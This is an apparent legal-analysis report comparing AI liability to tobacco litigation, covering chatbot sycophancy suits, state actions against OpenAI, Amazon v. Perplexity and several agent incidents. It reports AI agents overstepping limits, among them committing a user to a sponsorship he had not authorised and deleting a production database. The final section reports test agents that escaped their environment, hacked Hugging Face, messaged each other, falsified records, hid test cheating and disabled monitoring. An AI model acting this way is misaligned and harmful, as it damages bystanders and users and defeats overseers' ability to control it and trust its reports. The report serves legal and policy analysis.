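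People tend to like agreement, so an agreeable reply may beat a more honest one. Suppose the raters pick the agreeable reply 60% of the time. Under a common scoring formula, the difference between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds:

ln(60% ÷ 40%) ≈ 0.41

The difference is small, but training keeps pushing the chatbot towards the higher score, so a slight preference among raters can become consistent behaviour even if nobody at the company wanted it.

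OpenAI has acknowledged a case of this. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The update came out about two weeks after Adam Raine's death, so it is not evidence of what he experienced.

A language model does not retain past conversations by itself, so a chatbot's memory feature saves details about the user and adds them to the text the model reads before it replies. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI introduced this feature in 2024, switched it on by default, and used it to simulate a personal connection. Memory can also reinforce a delusion, because the chatbot's replies may build on it weeks after the user confided it. The same feature could help a chatbot detect that a user is getting worse.

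Character.AI's characters went further in imitating people. According to Garcia's complaint, they stuttered, wrote "Uhm", displayed the dots that show someone is typing, and often insisted that they were real.

These features are harder to separate from content than autoplay is. A social media company can change its feed without changing what users post, but a chatbot's flattery consists of the words it produces. Courts that follow Conway will have to decide whether a general tendency to flatter is a design feature or only the content of many individual replies.

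### The state suits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It accuses the company of deceptive and unfair practices and of creating a public nuisance. It also wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, alleging that he chose which features ChatGPT would have.

Much of Florida's complaint concerns advertising. OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers and promoted it for managing health care, but its advertisements did not mention that it could be wrong. Florida cites a study by broadcasters that found errors in about 45% of AI chatbots' answers about world events. The study tested several companies' chatbots, and only on questions about news, so it is weak evidence about teenagers' safety. ChatGPT also displays a notice that it can make mistakes, which OpenAI can cite in its defense, much as cigarette makers cited the warning on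 the pack.

On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They say ChatGPT has encouraged violence and suicide, given dangerous medical advice and reinforced delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of releasing "cyberhacking agents", in the words of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

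The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want limits on developing self-improving AI until OpenAI can show that such AI is aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That demand goes well beyond any injury to a ChatGPT user, and I doubt a state judge would grant it under a consumer protection law.

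OpenAI replied that its protections for young people lead the industry and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. It also called for policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, while 42 attorneys general from both parties had joined the 2023 litigation against Meta.

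As in New Mexico's case against Meta, the states do not have to explain why any particular person became ill, but they must show that OpenAI's statements were misleading. Courts often dismiss vague praise as sales talk, but an assurance to parents that a product is safe for teenagers is more specific.

### What the plaintiffs have shown so far

Like the smokers, the plaintiffs allege known harm, concealment and addictive design, but little evidence from inside the chatbot companies is public yet:

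| Condition | Alleged | Established so far |
|---|---|---|
| Known harm | Google refused to release a similar chatbot in 2021 on safety grounds; OpenAI released GPT-4o knowing that it would endanger minors | OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that safeguards could fail in long conversations |
| Concealment | OpenAI told parents ChatGPT was safe while ignoring internal warnings | OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe for teenagers; no court has found that it knew otherwise |
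| Addictive design | The companies used flattery, memory and human-like manners to make users dependent | The features exist, and OpenAI withdrew one update for flattery; no court has found that either company intended dependence |

The argument that the companies concealed risks is the weakest. OpenAI has published some unfavorable information about itself, which the cigarette makers did not do until lawsuits forced them to. Discovery could strengthen the argument, as it did against the cigarette makers, but it could also show that OpenAI took the risks seriously.

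### Evidence on dependence and distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had conversations about suicide, JURIST reported:

1.2 million ÷ 800 million = 0.15%

The company gave the same percentage for users who showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, for those who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI therefore knows that people in danger regularly use ChatGPT. The figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone worse, because any service this large will have many users who are ill for other reasons.

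The best experiment on dependence comes from researchers at MIT and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable by the end.

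The researchers assigned the type of conversation but not the amount of use, so they could not tell whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used the chatbot more. The type of conversation had small, mixed effects. Talking about personal matters, for example, slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence. Four weeks of light use by adults is weak evidence about a teenager who talks to a chatbot for hours every night.

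*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang et al., 2025) used software to analyse more than three million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. It found that a small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. This suggests that an average across all users could hide serious harm to a few.

Chatbots may also help some people. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and 3% (about 30 people) said it had stopped them from having suicidal thoughts. These students chose to use the app and judged its effect themselves, but a court considering the deaths should also take their reports into account.

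### The case for the companies

Proving what caused a suicide is difficult because suicides usually have several causes. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal, predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims will depend on causation and on the facts of each case. Smokers could rely on studies showing that smoking greatly increased the risk of lung cancer, but no comparable studies link chatbots to suicide. The families do often have a complete record of what the chatbot wrote, whereas Rose Cipollone's jurors had to reconstruct forty years of smoking largely from people's memories.

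Several of the users were also already unwell, which makes it harder to know what would have happened without the chatbot. Their condition does not excuse a company that made them worse, since the law usually protects vulnerable people too.

Civil liberties groups worry about the suits' effect on free speech. In Garcia, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression argued that developers build and train their models through "indisputably expressive decisions" (*Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal*, 2025). AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also disagrees with Conway's ruling. The concern is reasonable, because a government that could punish any chatbot answer it disliked would have great power over what people can learn.

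But the argument weakens the companies' other defenses. If a chatbot's replies express its developer's choices, the developer can less easily blame the user for them. It would also struggle to claim protection under Section 230, which covers only content supplied by others.

In another case, brought by a father over his son's suicide, Google is making the narrower argument that product liability doesn't suit a chatbot's changing outputs, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, whereas a car has one design that engineers can test. However, a company can measure how often its chatbot responds badly across thousands of test conversations, and a plaintiff could compare that rate with a safer model's.

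Some critics fear that judges will stretch the law because the facts are so sad. The law professor Eric Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early rulings like Conway's will encourage more suits, which could fail in the end or "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argues that a court sees the person a chatbot harmed but not the many it helped, so strict liability could discourage systems that do more good than harm.

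McGinnis's objection is strongest against a rule that makes a company pay for every death linked to its chatbot, and weaker against a design defect claim in a court that weighs the safety gained against the drawbacks of the change. Ending a conversation with a suicidal child and alerting a parent would take little away from other users, though a company would have to consider false alarms and children who are not safe at home.

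## Who answers for an agent that acts for its user

The families suing OpenAI blame ChatGPT for what it wrote. An AI agent can also spend money, make promises and delete files, so courts have to decide whose acts those are. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, took up one version of that question in a dispute about online shopping.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

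Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can find and buy products for its user. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block them.

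Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued.

The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the order because Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all. The judges relied on how the Assistant works, which another law firm describes in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*:

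1. The user tells the Assistant what to do on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The user's browser carries them out and communicates with Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly. The judges also reasoned that "whoever" means a person and that the Assistant, however advanced, is a tool, so it was the user who had accessed Amazon. Stockopedia reported that Judge Eric Tung had suggested a different description at the hearing, in which "the user is giving the key to Perplexity" and Perplexity then goes in.

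In this ruling, the judges only predicted who will win, and the case continues in the lower court. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, including negligence and product liability. They also left open the possibility of a different result for a maker that controls its agent more closely or whose servers contact the website directly.

A visit by an agent running in its maker's data centre might therefore count as the maker's, even if the user gave the same instruction and got the same product as with an agent running elsewhere. Where the agent runs makes some sense as a test in a law against break-ins, but it is a poor guide to who should pay for a bad purchase.

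Amazon asked the court to reconsider. A software trade group supported the request, arguing that the ruling created "profound uncertainty" about when a company answers for its agent, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

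### How a maker's win can expose its users

If the user is the one who accessed Amazon, the user is also the one who may have broken Amazon's rules. The judges noted that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service, so it could close a customer's account or, less plausibly, sue for breach of contract. Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, worries that people could run serious legal risks just by failing to check whether each website they use allows agents. But he also sees a case for enforcing Amazon's wishes, since it had made them clear.

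Criminal charges against users seem unlikely. The judges rejected Amazon's reading of the law partly because it might have turned ordinary users into criminals. EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed that reasoning. In 2021, the Supreme Court held that people allowed to use a computer system do not break the hacking law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose.

In later cases, a maker sued over an unwanted purchase might cite the ruling to argue that its agent is only a tool and that the user did the buying. But the argument could backfire, because product liability law exists largely for people whose tools were defective. Chatbot companies have been arguing that they provide a service, not a product, and a maker that calls its agent a tool would have a harder time arguing that.

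### The Davos sponsorship

One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a tiny technology startup in San Francisco, asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes how the agent spent the night searching for people connected with the event, texting them and negotiating at length with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning it had agreed, against Heyneman's instructions, to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship.

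Heyneman could not afford the commitment, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 (about $4,600) and went to Davos, so he lost much less than the amount committed.

Heyneman chose the goal and let the agent contact strangers while he slept. The agent selected the businessman and the terms. The startup Shortwave had built the agent, Tasklet, which could make such a promise without the user's approval. Shortwave's founder, Andrew Lee, told CBS News (*AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*) that these problems can arise when a user gives conflicting instructions. He added that his company does not recommend using agents for shopping because they are "fundamentally hard to trust". Such a warning helps a maker in court only if the customer receives it before the loss.

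### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database, the live copy its customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login problem stopped it. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token, a kind of password for software, that it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed deletions. Railway's system deleted the volume, which also held the backups, in nine seconds and without asking for confirmation.

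Some of PocketOS's customers had people arriving to collect cars and no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered the data.

More companies contributed to this loss than to the one in Davos:

| Choice | Davos | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Heyneman wanted a speech or meetings | PocketOS wanted a routine coding task done |
| The access | Heyneman let the agent send messages | PocketOS left a token where the agent could find it; Railway gave the token wide powers |
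| The harmful step | The agent agreed to a sponsorship | The agent deleted a storage volume |
| The missing check | Shortwave's product did not stop for approval | Neither Cursor nor Railway stopped the deletion |

PocketOS could have kept a recent backup somewhere else, which is ordinary good practice for a software company. But Crane wrote that Railway had not warned him how much the token could do. A jury could reasonably assign some of the fault to PocketOS, Cursor and Railway. The case against Anthropic would depend on whether its model was unusually prone to such actions and on what the company had told Cursor about them.

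The freedom-of-choice defence fits agents less well than it fits cigarettes, because a smoker chose to light each cigarette, whereas neither Heyneman nor Crane chose the step that caused the harm.

### Yao's scheme

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts look at the particular step that caused the harm and classify how the user and the AI system were working together at that point. The three categories are:

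- **Tool use.** The user controls each step, as with a calculator or a search engine. Ordinary product liability applies if the tool is defective.
- **Joint planning.** In one version the user sets the goal and the agent works out how to reach it. In the other the AI system gives advice and a person acts on it, like the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented.
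- **Autonomous drift.** The agent starts pursuing something the user never asked for. Yao compares this to an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for abandoning the job to do something else. An employer does not have to pay for harm done on a frolic, and in Yao's view the user should not have to pay for drift. The maker would be strictly liable for a design defect.

To classify a step, a court would put four questions to the agent's log, the record of its instructions, messages and actions. For the Davos sponsorship, the answers would probably be:

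| Question | Davos |
|---|---|
| Did the user set an overall goal? | Yes, a speaking slot or meetings |
| Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful one? | Yes, the sponsorship was a way to get him in |
| Was the step within the agent's permissions? | It went against his instructions, though the software's settings may have allowed it |
| Did the agent take a high-risk step without confirmation? | Yes, it committed him to a large payment |

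Yao treats the sponsorship as joint planning rather than drift, because the agent was still trying to get Heyneman to Davos. He compares the user to a client who hires an independent contractor and specifies only the result. Such a client is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongful methods. By analogy, Yao would hold the maker or deployer responsible if it let the agent make financial commitments without spending limits or approval. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to sign contracts.

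The comparison has a weakness. The law can excuse a human contractor's client partly because the contractor can be sued and made to pay. An agent has no money, so Yao has to put its maker in the contractor's place, although the maker never agreed to arrange anything in Davos.

The loss also came from a contract, whereas Yao's scheme is about torts, which include negligence and product liability. Under US law, a representative can bind the person they represent to a deal if that person's own conduct gave the other side good reason to believe the representative had authority. If the Swiss businessman had such a reason, Heyneman might have owed the money whatever category the step belonged to. Suing Shortwave would have been difficult too, because product liability law usually does not cover a purely financial loss. The gamblers who sued DraftKings in New York faced the same rule.

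Yao's emphasis on logs is more useful. Smokers needed decades of lawsuits to find out what cigarette makers knew, but a good log could show within days what an agent did and who approved it. The maker or deployer often controls the log, so Yao would let courts hold missing records against the company responsible for keeping them.

### The deployer's position

Heyneman was the agent's user, but the organisers in Davos were dealing with him through software he had chosen, much like customers dealing with a business through the chatbot on its website. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided that such a business is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers.

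After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought tickets at the normal price and applied, but the airline refused because its policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow claims after travel.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the argument. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. California has since passed a law that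 bars companies from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a wrong answer, not an action by an agent. But its reasoning would help the car rental businesses if they sued PocketOS, because they had no say in which coding agent the company used. It could also have helped the organisers in Davos against Heyneman, although an offer of $31,000 from a tiny startup might have prompted them to check it.

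The tribunal did not need to decide whether Air Canada could recover the money from whoever supplied the chatbot. Whether a deployer can recover money from a maker usually depends on their contract.

### What the contracts provide

Makers use their contracts to limit what they owe customers. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for example, capped its liability at what the customer had paid for the service in the previous twelve months, or $100 if that was more. For someone paying $20 a month, the cap would be:

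$20 × 12 = $240

That is less than 1% of the Davos sponsorship. US courts sometimes refuse to enforce such caps, for instance when a company was grossly negligent. Caps also do not bind bystanders, who never agreed to them.

Banks have also started to protect themselves. In October 2026, they found personal AI agents operating inside customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. In one week that month, several of the biggest US banks decided that outside agents could view accounts but not move money on their own (PYMNTS, *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*, 2026).

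In November Citi, PNC and Citizens told customers that they are responsible for what outside agents do with their accounts. JPMorgan and Bank of America announced similar policies in October. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the banks will not reverse an agent's transactions, even mistaken ones. Under Citi's terms, a customer is also responsible if hackers take over the agent or steal the login from it. Customers do not take on this added liability when they use Citi's own agents.

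The banks' argument is reasonable because they did not choose the agent, cannot test it and may not be able to tell it apart from a thief with the customer's password. Citi's exemption for its own agents is consistent with this argument, since Citi can control how those agents work. The exemption also gives customers a reason to avoid competitors' agents.

Federal law limits how much of the loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer a bank can pass on to the customer. According to Backbase, a banking software company, a customer who reports the transfer within two days loses at most $50. The protection does not cover transfers the customer authorised. Backbase's example is someone who lends a friend a card to buy a sandwich, and the friend uses it to buy a Tesla.

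The rule defines an unauthorised transfer as one that a person other than the customer starts without authority. If an agent is a tool and not a person, as the Ninth Circuit held under the hacking law, then its mistaken transfer is arguably the customer's own and the bank owes nothing. But a hacker is a person without authority, and customers cannot sign away their rights under the law behind the rule, so Citi's term on hacking looks easier to challenge than its term on mistakes. Citi could reply that the customer gave the agent the login voluntarily. Regulators are examining whether the banks' policies are unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

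American Express, by contrast, promises to protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error if they use an agent it has specified. The company can verify those agents when they make a purchase, so it has some control over the risk it accepts.

### How mock jurors divide the blame

If these disputes reach juries, some jurors will want to blame the AI system itself, which the law does not allow. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people reassign that blame. They recruited 199 people in the United States online and gave each two of four short cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the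 other three.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one case. One of them gave it 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had deleted important files "without checking with anyone first".

Three participants who gave identical first answers about the leaked manuscript illustrate what could happen next:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
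|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A moved all of the AI system's share to the deployer. B kept the other three parties' shares in the same proportions, so the victim's share rose to 10 ÷ 85, or about 12%. C moved blame towards the victim and the user and reduced the deployer's share. On a loss of $100,000 under pure comparative fault, the victim would receive $90,000 under A's split and $75,000 under C's.

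Participants blamed the AI system in 97 of their answers. In 71 of these (73%), some of its share went to the victim, the user or both. Many of those participants, like B, only scaled up their earlier percentages. Answers that went beyond such scaling, as C's did, made up 26 of 95, or 27%.

The lower figure is the better evidence that people shift blame away from the company, since scaling up is a natural way to fill a gap. Even that figure does not prove that the participants were wrong. In two of the four cases, the researchers wrote the story so that the deployer did not contribute to the harm, although participants blamed the AI system less often in those cases. Real jurors would also hear from lawyers and discuss the case with each other.

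Nguyen and colleagues also told some participants about rules that let a small change in the percentages of fault greatly change the damages, such as the rule that bars a victim who is half at fault from recovering damages. Participants rarely moved their answers across the threshold. Best and Donohue had concluded from real verdicts that juries do manipulate the percentages. Both findings could be right, because real jurors, unlike the participants, have met the injured person.

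Nguyen and colleagues suggest making careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the full compensation from either one. That would help if the user had no money, but the court would still deduct the victim's own share of the blame first, so a victim whose share had gone up would receive less.

### The case for holding users responsible

The best argument for user responsibility is that the user sets the goal, grants the access and gets the benefit. If Heyneman's agent had got him a free speaking slot, he would have kept it. Employers similarly profit from their employees' work, and they generally have to pay when an employee carelessly injures someone on the job. Kyle Wild, a software engineer who lets agents text his friends and pay his parking tickets, told The New York Times that "mistakes are going to happen," as they do with human employees.

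Users also know things the maker does not, such as how much money is in the account and whether a backup exists. They can often limit an agent's access or require it to ask before acting. If makers had to pay for every loss, they would probably charge careful users more to cover careless ones, or restrict what agents can do for everyone. The argument is especially strong for a software company like PocketOS, which should understand access tokens and backups.

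However, an employer can interview, train and supervise an employee, while most users cannot test how an agent will behave in an unfamiliar situation. Even experts can misjudge how an agent will behave, as when Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta's AI lab, asked one to organise her email and it began deleting messages by the thousands. The maker also profits from the agent, and can add an approval step for large payments or deletions for all its customers at once.

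The argument for user responsibility is therefore more convincing when an outsider seeks compensation than when the user and the maker divide the loss. Someone harmed by an agent should not have to work out which of several companies designed the faulty part. The user who sent the agent could pay first, then recover some or all of the money from the maker if a safer design would have prevented the harm. But a liability cap of $240 would leave the user with most of the loss.

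## When the maker's own agents do the harm

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was the agents' maker, deployer and user, and no customer was involved. Unlike Sebastian Heyneman and Jer Crane, who had chosen to use the agents that caused them trouble, Hugging Face was a bystander.

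The known damage was limited. The agents copied some internal data and code, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered the models it offers to the public, according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*.

### Bystanders and second-hand smoke

Cigarette makers had to deal with the issue of harm to bystanders once evidence about second-hand smoke began to build. In 1978 the polling firm Roper warned the Tobacco Institute that this was the most dangerous development the industry had yet faced. Roper explained that a smoker's harm to himself might be his own business, but his harm to a nonsmoker was not. The freedom-of-choice defence was therefore little use against the flight attendants in Broin.

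Even after the Broin settlement, a flight attendant who wanted compensation had to sue the cigarette companies separately and prove that smoke in the cabin had made her ill. Hugging Face would have less trouble proving the cause, because OpenAI has accepted that its agents were responsible. But the evidence may not always be so clear. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that the agents repeatedly tried to falsify the records of what they had done, though they mostly failed.

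A cigarette maker could also blame the smoker who lit the cigarette and the airline that allowed smoking on board. OpenAI has no one comparable to blame. It could argue that the victims were careless, since the agents used some login details that people had left exposed online. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, said of some of the accounts the agents reached on other services that "the front door was left open" (The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*). Under comparative fault, such carelessness might reduce the damages. However, the agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, and it is hard to blame a company for those.

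### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI published its main account of the incident on 26 August. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission and leaving messages for each other |
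| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security investigation after the agents caused an outage; it made repairs and then resumed testing |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reached its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to find out whether its own data was affected |
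| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected them to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its responsibility |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside reviewers published detailed reports |

OpenAI therefore took about a week to notice that its own agents had carried out the attack, and at one point asked Hugging Face about it. A plaintiff alleging negligence would probably concentrate on 27 June and 5 July, when OpenAI could have stopped the tests. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", but only "with the benefit of hindsight".

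It also says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board, which another team had seen in May. This would help OpenAI against a fraud claim, given the appeals court's doubts in the racketeering case about adding up what different employees knew. But it could hurt OpenAI in a negligence case, because a careful company makes sure such warnings reach the people in charge.

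### Concealment by a company that reports its own failure

For decades, cigarette makers denied what many of their own scientists believed. By contrast, OpenAI accepted responsibility the day after it connected the attack to its own agents, and Platformer notes that nobody required it to publish so much detail. A claim that OpenAI hid the attack would therefore be weak.

Critics object mainly to what OpenAI left out. In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier statement, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's 37-page August report omitted the exact instructions its researchers had given the agents, according to Forlini. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry in September, complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI told CyberScoop that it had investigated extensively and published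 a detailed report. Some redactions may be justified, since a full description of a security flaw can help other attackers.

Two claims in OpenAI's July statement (2026) also look doubtful now. OpenAI said its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but the internal alert came three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack. OpenAI also said the agents broke in to get the answers to their test. The outside reviewers found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mostly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could hide their cheating. OpenAI had described its findings as preliminary, so any errors may have been honest mistakes rather than fraud.

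Three reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI asked for the review but did not pay for it. The reviewers spent six days at the company and wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the omissions they identified.

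The review nevertheless left out much of what a court would want to know. It dealt mostly with what the agents did from 7 to 13 July, whereas a negligence case would depend on what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June and why they let the tests continue. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or how OpenAI had investigated. They also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to help analyse the records, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

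A stronger concealment claim concerns what OpenAI said before the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and robust monitoring while it had evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. To prove this, California would need internal documents, as the states did against the cigarette makers. But it might not have to prove that anyone lied, because the state's unfair competition law also covers statements likely to mislead people, whatever the company intended.

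### Anthropic's report and the police tip

Companies other than OpenAI had this problem too. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes further cases, in which Anthropic's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

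In July one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website marked the tip as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay includes the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it then took to tell the police. Only the second could be concealment, since a company cannot hide what it does not know about. But slow detection can be negligent, and it leaves the victim unable to respond.

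The police probably have little reason to sue over a tip that their website treated as spam. If an agent's mistake does only minor damage, discovery is unlikely to reveal it, and the public may have to rely on the maker to report it.

### The states' response

On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including any concerns or recommendations about extra safeguards for testing. They warned that courts could punish the company if it did not, as Judge Kessler had punished Philip Morris. They also wanted OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to stop such tests until it could show that it could control them.

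Stopping the tests could also be risky. OpenAI runs them to learn how well a model can hack before deciding what safeguards the public version needs, and it removes some protections because they would hide the model's full ability. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that such testing was "totally normal", but he thought OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world. The attorneys general did not rule out tests under proper control.

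On 24 August Alabama issued a subpoena for documents to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) called the Hugging Face incident an "AI lab leak". The eight states that sued OpenAI in October also cited the incident, and Iowa added a separate count about testing autonomous agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition. The state says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It wants a court to order changes, impose penalties and make OpenAI give up any profits from the disputed practices.

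Public nuisance suits this case better than strict product liability. The main model behind the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and product liability usually concerns products that a company supplies to others. Nuisance does not require a customer, but California will have to show a danger to the public, not only an injury to one company. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Those incidents could help show a continuing danger, though they may have differed greatly in seriousness. OpenAI said in July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

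The profits will be harder to recover, since nobody paid to use the prototype. California would have to show that OpenAI's testing practices increased its earnings in some other way, for example by letting it release other products sooner.

California also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The cigarette makers fought over their documents too. But a company may have legitimate objections to a subpoena, and only California's account of this dispute is public so far.

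OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta support the first point. But in a negligence case, following common practice is evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence, because a whole industry can be careless.

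The suit also illustrates Imwinkelried and McCall's worry that makers will have a reason to disclose less if each disclosure becomes evidence in a lawsuit. Boone notes that California uses OpenAI's own publications against it, including an October report that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring.

### Does "rogue" excuse the maker?

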